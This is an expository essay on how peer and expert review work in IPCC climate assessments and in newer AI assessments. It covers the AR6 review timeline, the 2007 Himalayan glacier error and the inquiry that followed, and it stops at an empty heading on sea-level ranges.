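# Peer review, credibility and speed in international scientific assessments of AI

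## What a scientific assessment is and what its reviewers do

A scientific assessment is a report for governments in which appointed experts judge what existing research shows, without doing new research. Governments have commissioned such reports on climate change since the late 1980s and on artificial intelligence since 2023, because ministers and negotiators cannot weigh thousands of papers themselves and need an assessment they can all trust. That trust depends largely on review, in which specialists who did not write the draft read it and object to what they think is wrong. But review takes months, and AI can change significantly in that time.

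The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the UN body, with 195 member governments, that has assessed climate science since 1988. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to write its reports, and each can take three to four years, according to the IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a workshop paper that the panel has not endorsed.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. Between full editions, its team publishes short reports called Key Updates.

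The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel. The panel must write one report a year and may add thematic briefs, which are short reports on one issue, when it thinks they are needed.

### Research papers, literature reviews and policy advice

IPCC authors read and judge other people's published research, whereas a research paper reports its authors' own work, such as an experiment or a model run. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report cites more than 66,000 sources (IPCC, 2024).

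A scientific assessment, like a literature review, summarises other people's work. Academics writing a literature review can choose their question and what to leave out, whereas assessment authors answer a question that somebody else has set. Governments agree the outline of an IPCC report before the writing starts, and the panel's scientific leaders choose the authors, typically from five or six nominees for every place. The authors must then state how sure they are of their findings, using what the IPCC calls calibrated uncertainty language. A finding gets high confidence when there are many good studies and they agree, and lower confidence when the studies are few, weak or disagree. Authors must also record scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus.

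A scientific assessment differs from policy advice in being "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive". The IPCC (2024) explains that its authors may set out projections, risks and the implications of possible responses, but "do not tell policymakers what actions to take". An author can write how fast emissions would have to fall to hold warming below some limit, but not that governments should hold it there. The AI bodies have adopted the same principle. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) call for a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report", and the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes no specific policy recommendations.

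Some scholars of the IPCC think nobody can fully follow this formula, and they have a point. One well-known IPCC chart colours climate risks from white through yellow to red as warming rises. The chart recommends nothing, but somebody had to decide at what level of warming the red begins. The formula probably works better as a limit on what authors may recommend than as a guarantee that their values stay out of the text.

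### Two kinds of review

In journal peer review, a few outside experts, usually anonymous, check a single paper before the journal publishes it. An editor picks these reviewers, who look at whether the methods support the conclusions. The authors reply, the editor accepts or rejects the paper, and at most journals readers never see the exchange.

Expert review, the checking of an assessment's draft by specialists who did not write it, differs from journal peer review. Journals have already reviewed most of the papers that an IPCC chapter cites, but not how the chapter selects and weighs them. Fifty sound papers can still produce a lopsided chapter if its authors overlooked thirty others. The IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (2013) therefore ask expert reviewers to comment on a draft's accuracy, completeness and overall balance.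 The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* explains that reviewers put themselves forward and the panel accepts those with relevant expertise. The chapter does not go to three anonymous referees, and no editor can reject it.

Authors must reply to every review comment, either accepting it or explaining why they do not. To make sure they do this properly, the IPCC appoints review editors, normally two to four for each chapter, who cannot be authors or reviewers of the same material. Review editors attend the meetings where authors work through the comments, advise on how to handle controversies, and submit a written report at the end. They cannot rewrite the text, which remains the lead authors' responsibility. If a serious scientific disagreement remains, the review editors make sure that an annex describes it.

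Governments also take part, and their power varies greatly by stage. In government review, they send written comments on a draft, which the authors must consider but need not accept. Later, in line-by-line approval, governments meet with the scientists present and agree on every sentence of the Summary for Policymakers (the short version of an assessment, written for governments). They only "accept" the long chapters behind the summary, which means they consider the chapters comprehensive, objective and balanced without having gone through the wording.

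Neither AI body has adopted line-by-line approval. The UN states that its panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over their text, although government-nominated experts commented on the draft.

Supporters of IPCC-style review often call it transparent and iterative. Transparent means that outsiders can see how the authors handled each objection. Once governments have accepted a report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so a sceptic who suspects that the authors buried a criticism can look it up and read the reason they gave. The drafts are confidential until then, so publication comes too late to help outsiders catch mistakes in them. If publication improves the text at all, it is because authors know that strangers will read their replies.

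The review is iterative. Experts comment on the first draft, the authors revise it, and then experts and governments review the second draft together. Reviewers can check the second draft against the first round of comments and repeat any objection the authors brushed aside. They also all see any passage added to satisfy one reviewer. The process is slow because the expert round normally lasts eight weeks, the joint round lasts at least eight, and the authors need time after each to revise. Sentences added to a chapter after the second round get no further expert review. That could be an argument for a third round, but the same problem would arise with anything added after it.

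### Which evidence counts, and until when

Reviewers can check a draft only against the evidence that the assessment's rules allow. IPCC authors give priority to papers that have passed journal peer review, but they may also use grey literature, meaning sources not published in journals, such as company, government and campaign reports. Grey literature contains much of what is known about how climate policies work in practice. Authors who use it must check its quality themselves, because no journal has done so. IPCC procedures exclude blogs, social networking sites and broadcasts, and treat newspapers and magazines as generally invalid sources of scientific information.

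A preprint is a research paper made public before journal peer review. IPCC authors can work from manuscripts still under review at a journal, but the journal has to accept the paper by the cut-off date, after which no new research can be added to the report. For the Sixth Assessment Report, that date fell roughly one to three months before the authors completed the final draft.

The IPCC's rules on sources would fit AI badly. AI researchers often post preprints without taking them through peer review, and the first evidence about a new system tends to come from the company that built it, sometimes in a blog post. An AI panel that copied the IPCC's rules would have better-vetted sources but would miss much of what its readers want to know. A panel that accepted any source would leave its own authors and reviewers to quickly do the checking that journals had not done.

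A cut-off date gives authors time to evaluate everything they cite. It also determines what counts as an error. The IPCC's protocol for correcting published reports covers only errors that the authors could have avoided with the information available when they wrote. It can't be used to add findings that arrived after the cut-off date, so an assessment can be badly out of date and still have no errors under the protocol.

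Lag is the time between a development and its appearance in a published assessment. Even a short lag can matter. Writing on the first International AI Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI shared test results for a new model, o3, that was much stronger than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that one of those results was a breakthrough many experts, himself included, had thought out of reach. In a Chair's note at the front, he told readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the writers assessed its risks.

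### The evidence dilemma

Lag matters because governments cannot be sure that it is safe to wait for the next edition. The AI reports call this the evidence dilemma, in which policymakers must either act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late to act. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes the 2025 edition at length on this point. Early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting could leave society unprepared, or even make mitigation impossible if capabilities leap suddenly. The 2026 edition attributes the dilemma to AI capabilities changing quickly while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Bengio and colleagues also treat early action as slightly riskier than the first edition did, warning that a hasty intervention may do harm or become entrenched.

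Waiting for the next assessment is seldom the only cautious option, because some kinds of regulation produce evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues for process regulation, which helps people identify and study risks before the substantive rules are settled, and warns that delaying for lack of "enough" evidence could impair policymakers' ability to act when they need to. For example, a requirement that companies publish their safety tests would be a policy that also produces data. Someone would still have to decide when the evidence justifies something more burdensome than disclosure.

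### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

The standard terms for judging whether an assessment works come from *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), a working paper from Harvard's Kennedy School. A journal version, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), made them widely known. The researchers studied water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries to learn why decision-makers use some scientific information and ignore the rest.

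Their answer has three parts: credibility, salience and legitimacy. Credibility is whether users find an assessment scientifically sound. Most users cannot test this themselves, so they rely on signs such as who took part and whether interests seemed to override science. Salience is whether users find the assessment relevant and timely; even good information fails here if it comes too late. Legitimacy is whether users think the process was fair and took their concerns into account.

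Cash and colleagues hold that an assessment needs enough salience, credibility and legitimacy at the same time, and with several audiences. They cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment as a failure of salience. It addressed questions that interested its scientists but not the governments in the biodiversity convention, and those governments largely ignored it. The early IPCC had trouble with legitimacy when participants from developing countries asked why so few of their scientists were involved.

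Cash and colleagues also claim that raising one quality can lower another. If officials help frame the questions, the answers will be more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has compromised the science. Excluding officials makes the science look less political, but it also makes it less relevant to the decisions people have to make. The qualities can also rise together, according to Cash and colleagues. Government review may be an example, since it lets states be heard and shows authors what their readers need.

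Under this scheme, each extra round of review should add credibility, and also legitimacy if it brings in people whom the authors had not heard from, but it leaves the report weeks or months more out of date. That delay has often been tolerable in climate science, but it is a much bigger problem in AI. The United Nations University policy brief *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* argues that the field needs faster reporting cycles than traditional panels have yet developed.

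A serious objection to the scheme is that it can explain almost any outcome after the event. All three qualities are perceptions, and they differ from one audience to the next. An assessment fails if it falls below a threshold on any of them, but Cash and colleagues do not locate the thresholds; their point is "not where the thresholds are, but simply that they exist". So if governments ignore a report, some quality must have been too low, and an analyst can usually find one that seems to fit. It is hard to say what observation would count against the scheme.

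If credibility is defined as a perception, a report with a wrong number that nobody has noticed is as credible as one with the right number. Cash and colleagues partly anticipate this problem, since they expect users to revise their trust as they learn whether the scientists were right. But that can take years, and a trusted report may be wrong in the meantime. Showing that reviewers caught an assessment's mistakes therefore requires different evidence from showing that readers believed it.

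## How the Sixth Assessment Report on climate was reviewed

On 9 August 2021 the IPCC published the first volume of its Sixth Assessment Report, on the physical science of climate change. Working Group I, one of three groups of scientists who write the IPCC's main reports, had produced about 2,500 pages, with a Summary for Policymakers of about 30. The work took a little over four years from the meeting that produced the outline. Because the IPCC later put the drafts, comments and replies online, anyone can follow the review almost comment by comment.

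The dates below come from the IPCC's *Review and Scoping process of the Working group I contribution*, *AR6 WGI Schedule* (2018), revised schedule (2020) and *Sixth Assessment Report Fact Sheet* (2021).

| Step | Date | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping meeting in Addis Ababa | 1–5 May 2017 | |
| Governments approve the outline | September 2017 | |
| Selection of authors | 29–30 January 2018 | |
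| Authors review a rough draft among themselves | 29 October–25 November 2018 (planned) | |
| Expert review of the first draft | 29 April–23 June 2019 | 23,462 |
| Expert and government review of the second draft | 2 March–5 June 2020 | 51,387 |
| Cut-off date for new research | 31 January 2021 | |
| Government review of the final draft | 26 April–20 June 2021 (planned) | 3,158 |
| Line-by-line approval of the summary | 26 July–6 August 2021 | |
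| Publication | 9 August 2021 | |

Outsiders had a draft for only about seven of those 51 months, even counting the approval meeting. Most of the time that review added was spent on revision afterwards. Authors took more than six months to produce a second draft after the first round of comments, and about nine to produce the final draft after the second round, though they were also adding new research during that time.

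### Choosing the questions and the authors

In September 2016 the IPCC asked governments in a questionnaire which policy questions and scientific topics the assessment should address. The scientists at the Addis Ababa meeting had these answers when they drafted the outline, which governments then approved.

The call for authors went out on 15 September 2017 and closed six weeks later. The IPCC counts 234 authors from 64 countries, although Climate Service Center Germany's *IPCC AR6 made easy* and some other summaries give 66 countries. Of the 234, 36 were review editors and the other 198 drafted the text, 31 as coordinating lead authors, who ran the chapters, and 167 as lead authors. Of the whole group, 63% were new to the IPCC, 41% came from developing countries or economies in transition, 28% were women, and most had other jobs.

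### Two drafts and 78,000 comments

The authors first reviewed each other's work. In autumn 2018 they circulated a rough internal draft, with placeholders for missing text, mainly to find gaps and overlaps between chapters. Outside experts got the first complete draft in April 2019.

Under the 2018 schedule, authors submitted that draft on 7 April 2019 and received the compiled comments on 1 July. One of the volume's authors describes responding to them in *Peer Review* (2022), a chapter in a scholarly book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme. Authors had already rewritten much of the text by the time the comments arrived, so they had to move between a spreadsheet, the old draft and the new one to reply. Many comments also cited papers that the authors had never read and now had to read quickly. The writer found the process somewhat chaotic but thinks it "dramatically improved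 the draft".

The second draft went out on 2 March 2020, as the pandemic was closing universities. The IPCC (2020) surveyed governments and scientists and extended the review by six weeks, to 5 June. This round drew more than twice as many comments as the first, partly because governments took part and partly because reviewers also had a draft of the Summary for Policymakers to read. A last round, for governments only, added 3,158 comments, bringing the total to 78,007. The IPCC counts 1,891 individual expert reviewers and 47 governments, so about three-quarters of the panel's member governments sent no comments on the volume.

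The total number of comments, often quoted as a sign of rigour, shows how much work reviewers put in but is a poor measure of how many faults they found. The IPCC has published a 266-page file of comments on the second draft of Chapter 7, which covers the Earth's energy budget. In the first entry, a reviewer congratulates the authors on an excellent chapter, and they reply with thanks. Six of the first 29 comments contain only praise.

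The usual figure of "over 14,000" papers cited is roughly right. Carbon Brief's *What 13,500 citations reveal about the IPCC’s climate science report* analysed about 13,500 references and estimated that only 11 were in a language other than English.

The cut-off date was 31 January 2021, almost eight months after expert review had closed, so authors could add research that no outside expert would see in the draft. They had good reasons to add some of it, since reviewers had asked for new material and journals needed time to accept papers already under review. The authors checked one another's chapters again that winter, and governments received the final draft. Still, the newest evidence in the volume had received the least outside checking, and it was at least six months old when readers first saw it.

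### One comment and its reply

Comment 79937 on the second draft concerned how scientists compare greenhouse gases. Methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide, tonne for tonne, but it disappears from the air much sooner. Scientists compare the two using global warming potential, which is the heat that a tonne of a gas traps over a chosen period, divided by the heat that a tonne of carbon dioxide traps over the same period. Methane's global warming potential is about 80 over 20 years and just under 30 over 100 years. A government that uses the first figure will think cutting methane much more urgent than one that uses the second.

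The second draft of Chapter 7 gave no global warming potential (GWP) figures for periods shorter than 50 years. Valentin Foltescu, a reviewer listed under India, objected that the two previous assessments had included 20-year values (GWP20), that policymakers with near-term climate plans relied on them, and that the authors had given no reason for dropping them. The authors replied, "Taken into account. We have now included GWP20 in the assessment." The published volume discusses GWP20, as the fluorocarbon industry body EFCTC noted in *IPCC AR6 discusses the use of 100-year and 20-year GWPs*.

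Review worked roughly as it should here. A reviewer noticed an omission that mattered to users, the authors fixed it, and anyone can read the exchange. But Foltescu had also asked for a second kind of measure, based on temperature, over 10 and 20 years. The authors did not mention this request in their reply, and they never explained why they had originally left out the short periods.

Most of the comment matches, nearly word for word, a text in the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *SAP Comments and Recommendations for IPCC AR6 Second Order Draft*, so it was not entirely one man's opinion. The coalition (CCAC) is a partnership of governments and other organisations that works to cut methane, soot and other short-lived pollutants. Its scientific advisers had circulated the document to help reviewers decide where to comment.

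That is not improper, and the advisers seem to have been right about the missing figures. But it means that several reviewers who make the same point may not have reached it independently. Open review probably also favours groups organised enough to read a draft together and tell their members which pages to look at.

### Who the reviewers are

*Peer Review* quotes the IPCC's explanation that it accepts everyone who registers as an expert reviewer "unless they fail to demonstrate any relevant qualification". This could build authority, because more readers with different backgrounds should catch more mistakes, and critics who could have taken part will find it harder to complain that the IPCC shut them out.

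The pool of reviewers is narrower than the rule suggests. Most are men, and most come from developed countries, despite the IPCC's efforts to recruit others. The review is in English, which discourages some people who could contribute. This is a weakness in a worldwide assessment, because a reviewer in Oslo is less likely than one in the region to notice that a chapter has missed research on rainfall in the Sahel.

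The review was also open to people with no scientific affiliation and no publications beyond blog posts. Some of them were among the most active reviewers of the first draft. Some submitted blogs and personal "audits" as evidence, but *Peer Review* reports that these unaffiliated reviewers occasionally found significant errors. That is a decent argument for including them, though it takes up hours of authors' time.

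Reviewers' names appear beside their comments, so authors may give more weight to a famous scientist than to an unknown one making an equally good point. Expertise and prestige are hard to tell apart, and hiding the names would make it harder for readers to see who had lobbied for what.

### What the comments change

Authors must answer every comment in writing, so the IPCC can show critics that it answered their objections, even if they disagree with the answers. One reviewer of Chapter 7, François Gervais, complained that a coordinating lead author had cited himself at least 32 times while the chapter ignored papers suggesting that the climate is not very sensitive to carbon dioxide. The authors replied that he had made the same comment, word for word, on the first draft, and that many papers on his list did not show what its compilers thought they showed.

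Of those first 29 comments on Chapter 7, the authors marked two as accepted, 12 as "taken into account", five as rejected and the other 10 as merely noted. These were general remarks about the chapter, so the proportions may be different for the thousands of comments on particular lines. A comment marked "taken into account" did not always lead to the change the reviewer wanted. When Peter Thorne, a climate scientist, suggested swapping two sections, the authors gave his comment that label but explained that they had only cut some repetition. They did put a finding about climate feedbacks in the chapter's executive summary when he asked them to.

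The authors explained some of their rejections much more fully than others. Christophe Cassou asked why Chapter 4, on future climate, had not used every available run of each climate model. The authors replied that this would tilt the results towards the models that had been run most often. Sonia Seneviratne, who studies climate extremes, sent three comments asking for more in Chapter 7 on how land use affects climate, with references. The authors rejected each in a single sentence, saying the chapter did not cover regional effects, extremes or mitigation.

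They may well have been right, since other chapters did cover such things. But a written reply does not always answer the question. The Russian government asked why the estimated warming effect of black carbon, or soot, had fallen by at least half since the previous assessment. The authors replied that the figure had moved to Chapter 6, so the comment was "no longer relevant to Ch. 7". Somebody reading only that file would not learn why the estimate had changed.

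Reviewers have most trouble when they object to how a report frames a whole issue. *Peer Review* describes a study by Hansson and colleagues of review comments on the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. Many reviewers were uneasy that the draft treated growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide as workable on an enormous scale. The framing survived, and Hansson and colleagues found that authors had fended off criticism partly by saying they were not allowed to prescribe policy. *Peer Review* admits that its writer sometimes used the same defence on the 2021 volume.

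Review seems to work well for adding a missing number, paper or explanation, but much less well for getting authors to rethink their approach. This is partly because a chapter team could not easily start again by the time outsiders saw a full draft in 2019, two years after governments approved the outline.

### The cost of answering everyone

After the volume came out, its leaders and staff asked the 234 authors and review editors how the process had gone. *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors’ Survey* (Connors, Pirani and colleagues, 2023) reports answers from 152 of them. Many said that having to reply to every comment was a significant burden. There were nearly 400 comments for each person who drafted text, and authors worked through them in spreadsheets they had to merge by hand.

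Respondents were especially doubtful about the first round, because so much changed between the two drafts that many of their replies became obsolete. Some wanted to stop answering comments on the first draft, or to stop answering editorial comments. Others suggested software to group similar comments so that authors could see the main complaints early. But several defended the system despite the work it required. One coordinating lead author called it "very open and transparent" and wanted it to stay that way.

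These views come from people who had just spent years on the report, and were collected by the people who had managed it, so they probably reflect some pride in the process. Their complaints are more informative, and are consistent with the figures. Comments on Working Group I's reports more than doubled between the 2007 and 2021 assessments, and the research literature grew even faster. Yet the author team for the 2021 report was smaller than for the assessment immediately before it. An outside inquiry into the IPCC had already warned in 2010 that hurried authors might not give every comment enough attention.

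Review editors are supposed to prevent this, but how well they do it depends on who is appointed. *Peer Review* gives a first-hand account of a chapter of about 100,000 words that had three review editors. One was exceptionally diligent and the other two were less so, understandably, since they too had day jobs and thousands of comments to read. As a further check, IPCC staff went through the comments on both drafts again late in the process and made chapter teams answer any they had missed or put off.

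### Approving the summary line by line

Few ministers will read 2,500 pages, so the wording of the 30-page summary matters a great deal. Governments comment on a first version alongside the second draft of the chapters, send written comments on a revised version, and then meet to approve it. At the meeting, delegates propose changes and the scientists tell them whether the evidence supports the new wording, until nobody objects. In 2021 they held this meeting online for the first time, over 12 days.

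The argument for this laborious process is that it commits governments to the result. A government that has agreed to a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it at the next climate negotiations. Even the governments of oil-exporting countries agreed to the first finding in the 2021 summary, "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land." Journal peer review could not have given that sentence the same political force, however sound the science.

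Critics reply that governments use the meeting to weaken what scientists have written. Their standard example is the April 2014 meeting in Berlin, which approved the Summary for Policymakers of Working Group III's report on cutting emissions. Charts and text in the draft grouped countries by income and showed how each group's emissions had grown. Several governments feared that such groupings would be used against them in the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement, and the material was removed. Governments also cut most of the section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter behind that section, protested in an open letter to the group's leaders. He thought the changes damaged the summary's scientific integrity, and suggested that "Summary by Policymakers" would be a more accurate title. He did not blame the delegates, whose job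 was to look after their countries' interests.

Defenders of approval point out that governments cannot write whatever they like. Under IPCC procedures, approval means that the summary is consistent with the facts in the chapters, and coordinating lead authors are consulted to ensure this. The need for consensus also limits what any one country can force through. As Stavins himself stressed, governments in the Berlin case did not change the chapters, and the deleted material remained available in the longer report.

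That is a good answer to the charge that governments falsify the science, but not to the complaint about Berlin, which was about omission. A summary can leave out every awkward finding and still be consistent with the chapters. The readers the IPCC writes the summary for are also the least likely to look for what is missing.

The consistency rule also allows authors to change chapters that governments have already accepted, where this is necessary to match the approved summary, provided that they list the changes in writing. Such changes have caused trouble before. At a meeting in Madrid in November 1995, governments argued at length over whether humans were already affecting the climate. Saudi Arabia and some other oil producers wanted weaker wording. The governments eventually agreed that "the balance of evidence suggests" a discernible human influence, and the scientist Ben Santer then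 revised his chapter to include the agreed sentence. Frederick Seitz, a physicist, and others accused the IPCC of corrupting peer review. *Peer Review* calls the accusation demonstrably untrue, because the participating governments had agreed to the changes. But the rules had been vague about how review should end, and in 1999 the IPCC revised them and created the job of review editor.

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach et al., 2016) compared successive versions of several summaries and found that government revisions generally made them longer, so the cuts in Berlin don't show that governments mostly remove text. A longer summary is not necessarily stronger, because a few deletions can matter more than pages of added explanation. Still, governments seem to spend much of a typical approval meeting clarifying and qualifying the text, and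 only occasionally fight over something that could affect a negotiation.

The final government review and the approval meeting together took about 15 weeks out of more than four years, so approval is not the main reason IPCC reports are slow. Dropping these two steps would save some time but would lose the governments' commitment to the text.

### Whether review is why people trust the IPCC

People who study the IPCC tend to assume that its review process explains much of its standing. *Peer Review* opens by claiming that the panel's scientific authority rests heavily on that process. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) urges NeurIPS, the AI field's leading research conference, to learn from the IPCC. He attributes the panel's credibility partly to repeated external review, government involvement in choosing experts, and the care taken to keep those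 experts independent.

These are reasonable judgements, but neither work measures what users think. That would be difficult because the IPCC has always combined review with well-known authors, a UN mandate and government approval, so nobody can observe how much users would trust it without the review. Most readers of the 2021 summary surely never opened a file of review comments. If the files affected their trust, they probably did so indirectly, because journalists, officials and other scientists knew that the checking had been done and that they could inspect it.

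The way opponents behave is some indirect evidence that review procedure affects credibility. In 1996 Seitz attacked the IPCC's review procedure instead of arguing only about temperature records and climate models, presumably because he thought that people who couldn't follow the science would care whether the IPCC had broken its own rules. The IPCC evidently thought so too, since it changed the rules.

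A recent American report shows what can happen when a government skips most of these steps. In spring 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, picked five researchers known for doubting mainstream climate science to review the effects of greenhouse gases. They began in early April and had until 28 May to deliver a draft. The Department of Energy published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate* on 29 July, after an internal review, and only then asked the public for comments. On the same day the Environmental Protection Agency cited it in a proposal to withdraw the official finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. In early September, more than 85 scientists published a rebuttal of over 400 pages, accusing the five researchers of selecting evidence and misrepresenting research. Two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the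 Union of Concerned Scientists, had already sued, and in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires balanced membership and open meetings. Speed was only part of the problem, because five like-minded researchers could have written an equally one-sided report in four years. The rebuttal took only about a month, and the department could have had that criticism before publication if it had asked.

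## The false glacier date and the incomplete sea-level range in the 2007 climate report

A slow review can also fail. The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report came out in 2007 after the usual rounds of expert and government review, and its drafts drew about 90,000 comments. Even so, Working Group II, which covers the effects of climate change on people and nature, published a false date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers. Working Group I, which covers the physical science, published a range for sea-level rise that left out a faster flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, which was what many specialists feared most.

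### Where the 2035 date came from

Working Group II wrote in its chapter on Asia that Himalayan glaciers were shrinking faster than any others and would very probably disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. In the next sentence, it wrote that their total area would probably shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. Even a reader who knew nothing about glaciers could see that these predictions contradict each other, because glaciers that have disappeared cannot still cover 100,000 square kilometres.

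The 2007 report was wrong about both the area of the Himalayan glaciers and the date they would disappear. *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, a letter to *Science* by Cogley, Kargel and colleagues (2010), puts their area at about 33,000 square kilometres, a third of the size to which the report said they would shrink. To vanish by 2035, the glaciers would have had to lose ice 25 times as fast after 1999 as they had over the previous four decades.

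The chapter cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which is grey literature. WWF had relied on a 1999 article in *New Scientist*, based on an interview with the Indian glaciologist Syed Iqbal Hasnain. There is no such date in the unpublished study by Hasnain behind the story, and he denies having given one, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Himalayan glaciers gone by 2035?*

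The claim probably came from an April 1999 article in *Down to Earth*, an Indian environmental magazine, rather than from the WWF report. Banerjee and Collins (2010) compared the texts in *Drilling Down* and found that most of the wording matches the article. The chapter's table of retreating glaciers matches too, including a mistake in arithmetic. The Pindari glacier retreated 2,840 metres in the 121 years to 1966, or about 23 metres a year. The magazine and the IPCC both gave 135 metres, the result of dividing by 21 instead of 121, whereas WWF had the right figure. The magazine had also misquoted a 1996 paper by the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov, who expected the total area of glaciers outside the polar regions to shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350, not 2035.

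### What the reviewers asked

The Asia chapter received 1,553 comments over two drafts. Six experts reviewed the first draft's section on glaciers and none criticised the claim, according to *Climate change assessments* (2010), an inquiry report by the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies.

Reviewers of the second draft did better. David Saltz, of Ben-Gurion University in Israel, noticed the contradiction and wrote, "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors replied, "Missed to clarify this one", but did not change the text. Hayley Fowler, of Newcastle University, doubted that the claim held for the large glaciers of the Karakoram, in the west of the region, where measurements suggested that the ice was expanding. She named papers for the authors to read. They replied that they could not get hold of the papers and would consider them for the final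 version, but they never used them. The Japanese government twice questioned how probable the melting was. In response, the authors added "likely" to the sentence about area but did not change the one about disappearance.

Another review comment may have made the false claim look better supported. Clair Hanson, a member of Working Group II's staff, complained that the section had only one reference. The authors replied that they had added more, one of which was the WWF report. Banerjee and Collins suspect that an author noticed the passage had no source, searched for one and attached the nearest match. They call this speculation, but it fits the order of events.

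Reviewers made many comments, some of them good, but the authors often did not act on them. In eight replies on this section, the authors indicated that they had revised the text, but in five of those cases the final text was the same. Still, no reviewer plainly told them that the date was impossible. The people best placed to do so were in Working Group I. RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, pointed out that this group's volume had a sound 45-page chapter on snow and ice by leading glacier experts. One of those experts, Georg Kaser, says he wrote to Murari Lal, a lead author of the Asia chapter, a few months before publication. Lal says he never received the letter. Climate Audit's *Glaciers and Sunday in England* (2010), a post on a blog critical of the IPCC, quotes both men from press reports.

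The way Working Group II chose its authors probably contributed. In its regional chapters, most authors came from the region concerned, and five of the seven chapters had at most one contributing author from elsewhere. The InterAcademy Council supported seeking local experts but thought the practice sometimes excluded more knowledgeable people from outside the region.

Government review seems to have limited the damage. When similar material appeared in a draft of the Summary for Policymakers, the Indian government called it "a very drastic conclusion" and asked the authors to cite a source or delete it. The authors removed the boxes that contained it and shortened the regional text, and the 2035 date did not reach the final summary. They may have made these cuts to save space rather than to address the objection. Still, the Indian government was right to object, although critics usually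 accuse governments of weakening the science at this stage.

### The admission and its effect on trust

The claim went uncorrected for almost three years. On 20 January 2010 the IPCC (2010) admitted that the paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" and that its authors had not properly applied the panel's standards of evidence. The panel's leaders expressed regret but defended their broader conclusion that mountain glaciers would lose ice faster during the century, reducing water supplies. They did not mention that reviewers had questioned the paragraph before publication.

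The broader conclusion has held up. In its next assessment, the IPCC projected that Himalayan glaciers would shrink by 45% by 2100 with 1.8°C of warming, or 68% with 3.7°C, according to Scientific American's *IPCC Finally Acknowledges Its “Himalayan Blunder”*. In The Conversation's *Two-thirds of glacier ice in the Himalayas will be lost by 2100*, a glacier researcher writes that the scandal prompted a flurry of new research.

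The error's effect on public trust is harder to determine. The InterAcademy Council refers to opinion polls in the United States and Britain that showed waning confidence in climate science, but gives no figures. The admission also came about two months after someone released private emails between climate scientists, many of them IPCC contributors, which critics took as proof that the scientists had misrepresented data. The effects of the two events cannot be separated in the polls, and confidence in climate science is not quite the same as confidence in the IPCC. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, however, examined Working Group II's volume for errors and concluded that the main findings still stood.

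### The InterAcademy Council's inquiry

In March 2010 the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council to investigate. The council appointed a committee of 12, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, a former president of Princeton University. The committee studied how the IPCC prepared, reviewed and managed its reports and how it dealt with the public, but did not reassess the climate science. More than 400 people gave evidence.

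The committee finished on 30 August, four months after it began. Twelve outside experts reviewed its draft within a month, faster than the IPCC review process it was examining. The committee had a much smaller job than an IPCC author team, however, and admitted that it had no time for some issues.

Shapiro's committee judged the IPCC's process successful overall. In the glacier case, it blamed the authors for not considering good comments carefully and the review editors for not making them do so. Almost everyone it consulted wanted review editors to have more authority. The committee also thought review editors were not truly independent, because the scientists in charge of each volume chose them.

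The committee found the rules on grey literature adequate but said authors did not always follow them. Authors were supposed to flag sources that had not been peer reviewed, but the committee found few flagged in the whole assessment. It did not want to ban such sources, since that would mean ignoring valuable information. In the IPCC's 2001 assessment, journal articles made up 84% of the references for Working Group I, but only 59% for Working Group II and 36% for Working Group III, which covers ways of cutting emissions.

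The committee's most practical proposal was a way to handle the volume of review comments. Review editors would write a short summary of the most serious criticisms soon after each round. The authors would answer those in detail, reply briefly to other substantive comments, and ignore editorial ones. The committee also urged the IPCC to enforce its rules on sources, state which kinds of source were unacceptable, encourage review editors to use their full authority, and set up an executive committee that could act between annual meetings.

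The IPCC adopted much of this. At a meeting in Abu Dhabi in May 2011, governments created the executive committee and adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–13 May 2011* (2011) records. They also adopted the IPCC (2011) protocol for correcting errors, which the panel's leaders had been discussing in May 2010, before the inquiry finished. The panel amended its procedures for preparing reports, and its current rules list unacceptable sources.

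During the 2021 assessment, staff chased up unanswered comments, which gave review editors the kind of support the inquiry had suggested. But authors still had to answer every comment, so the proposal to concentrate on the serious ones had little effect where it was most needed. A reader would probably have noticed Saltz's objection in a ranked list of a dozen, but it was much easier to overlook in a spreadsheet of 1,553 comments.

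### What the sea-level range left out

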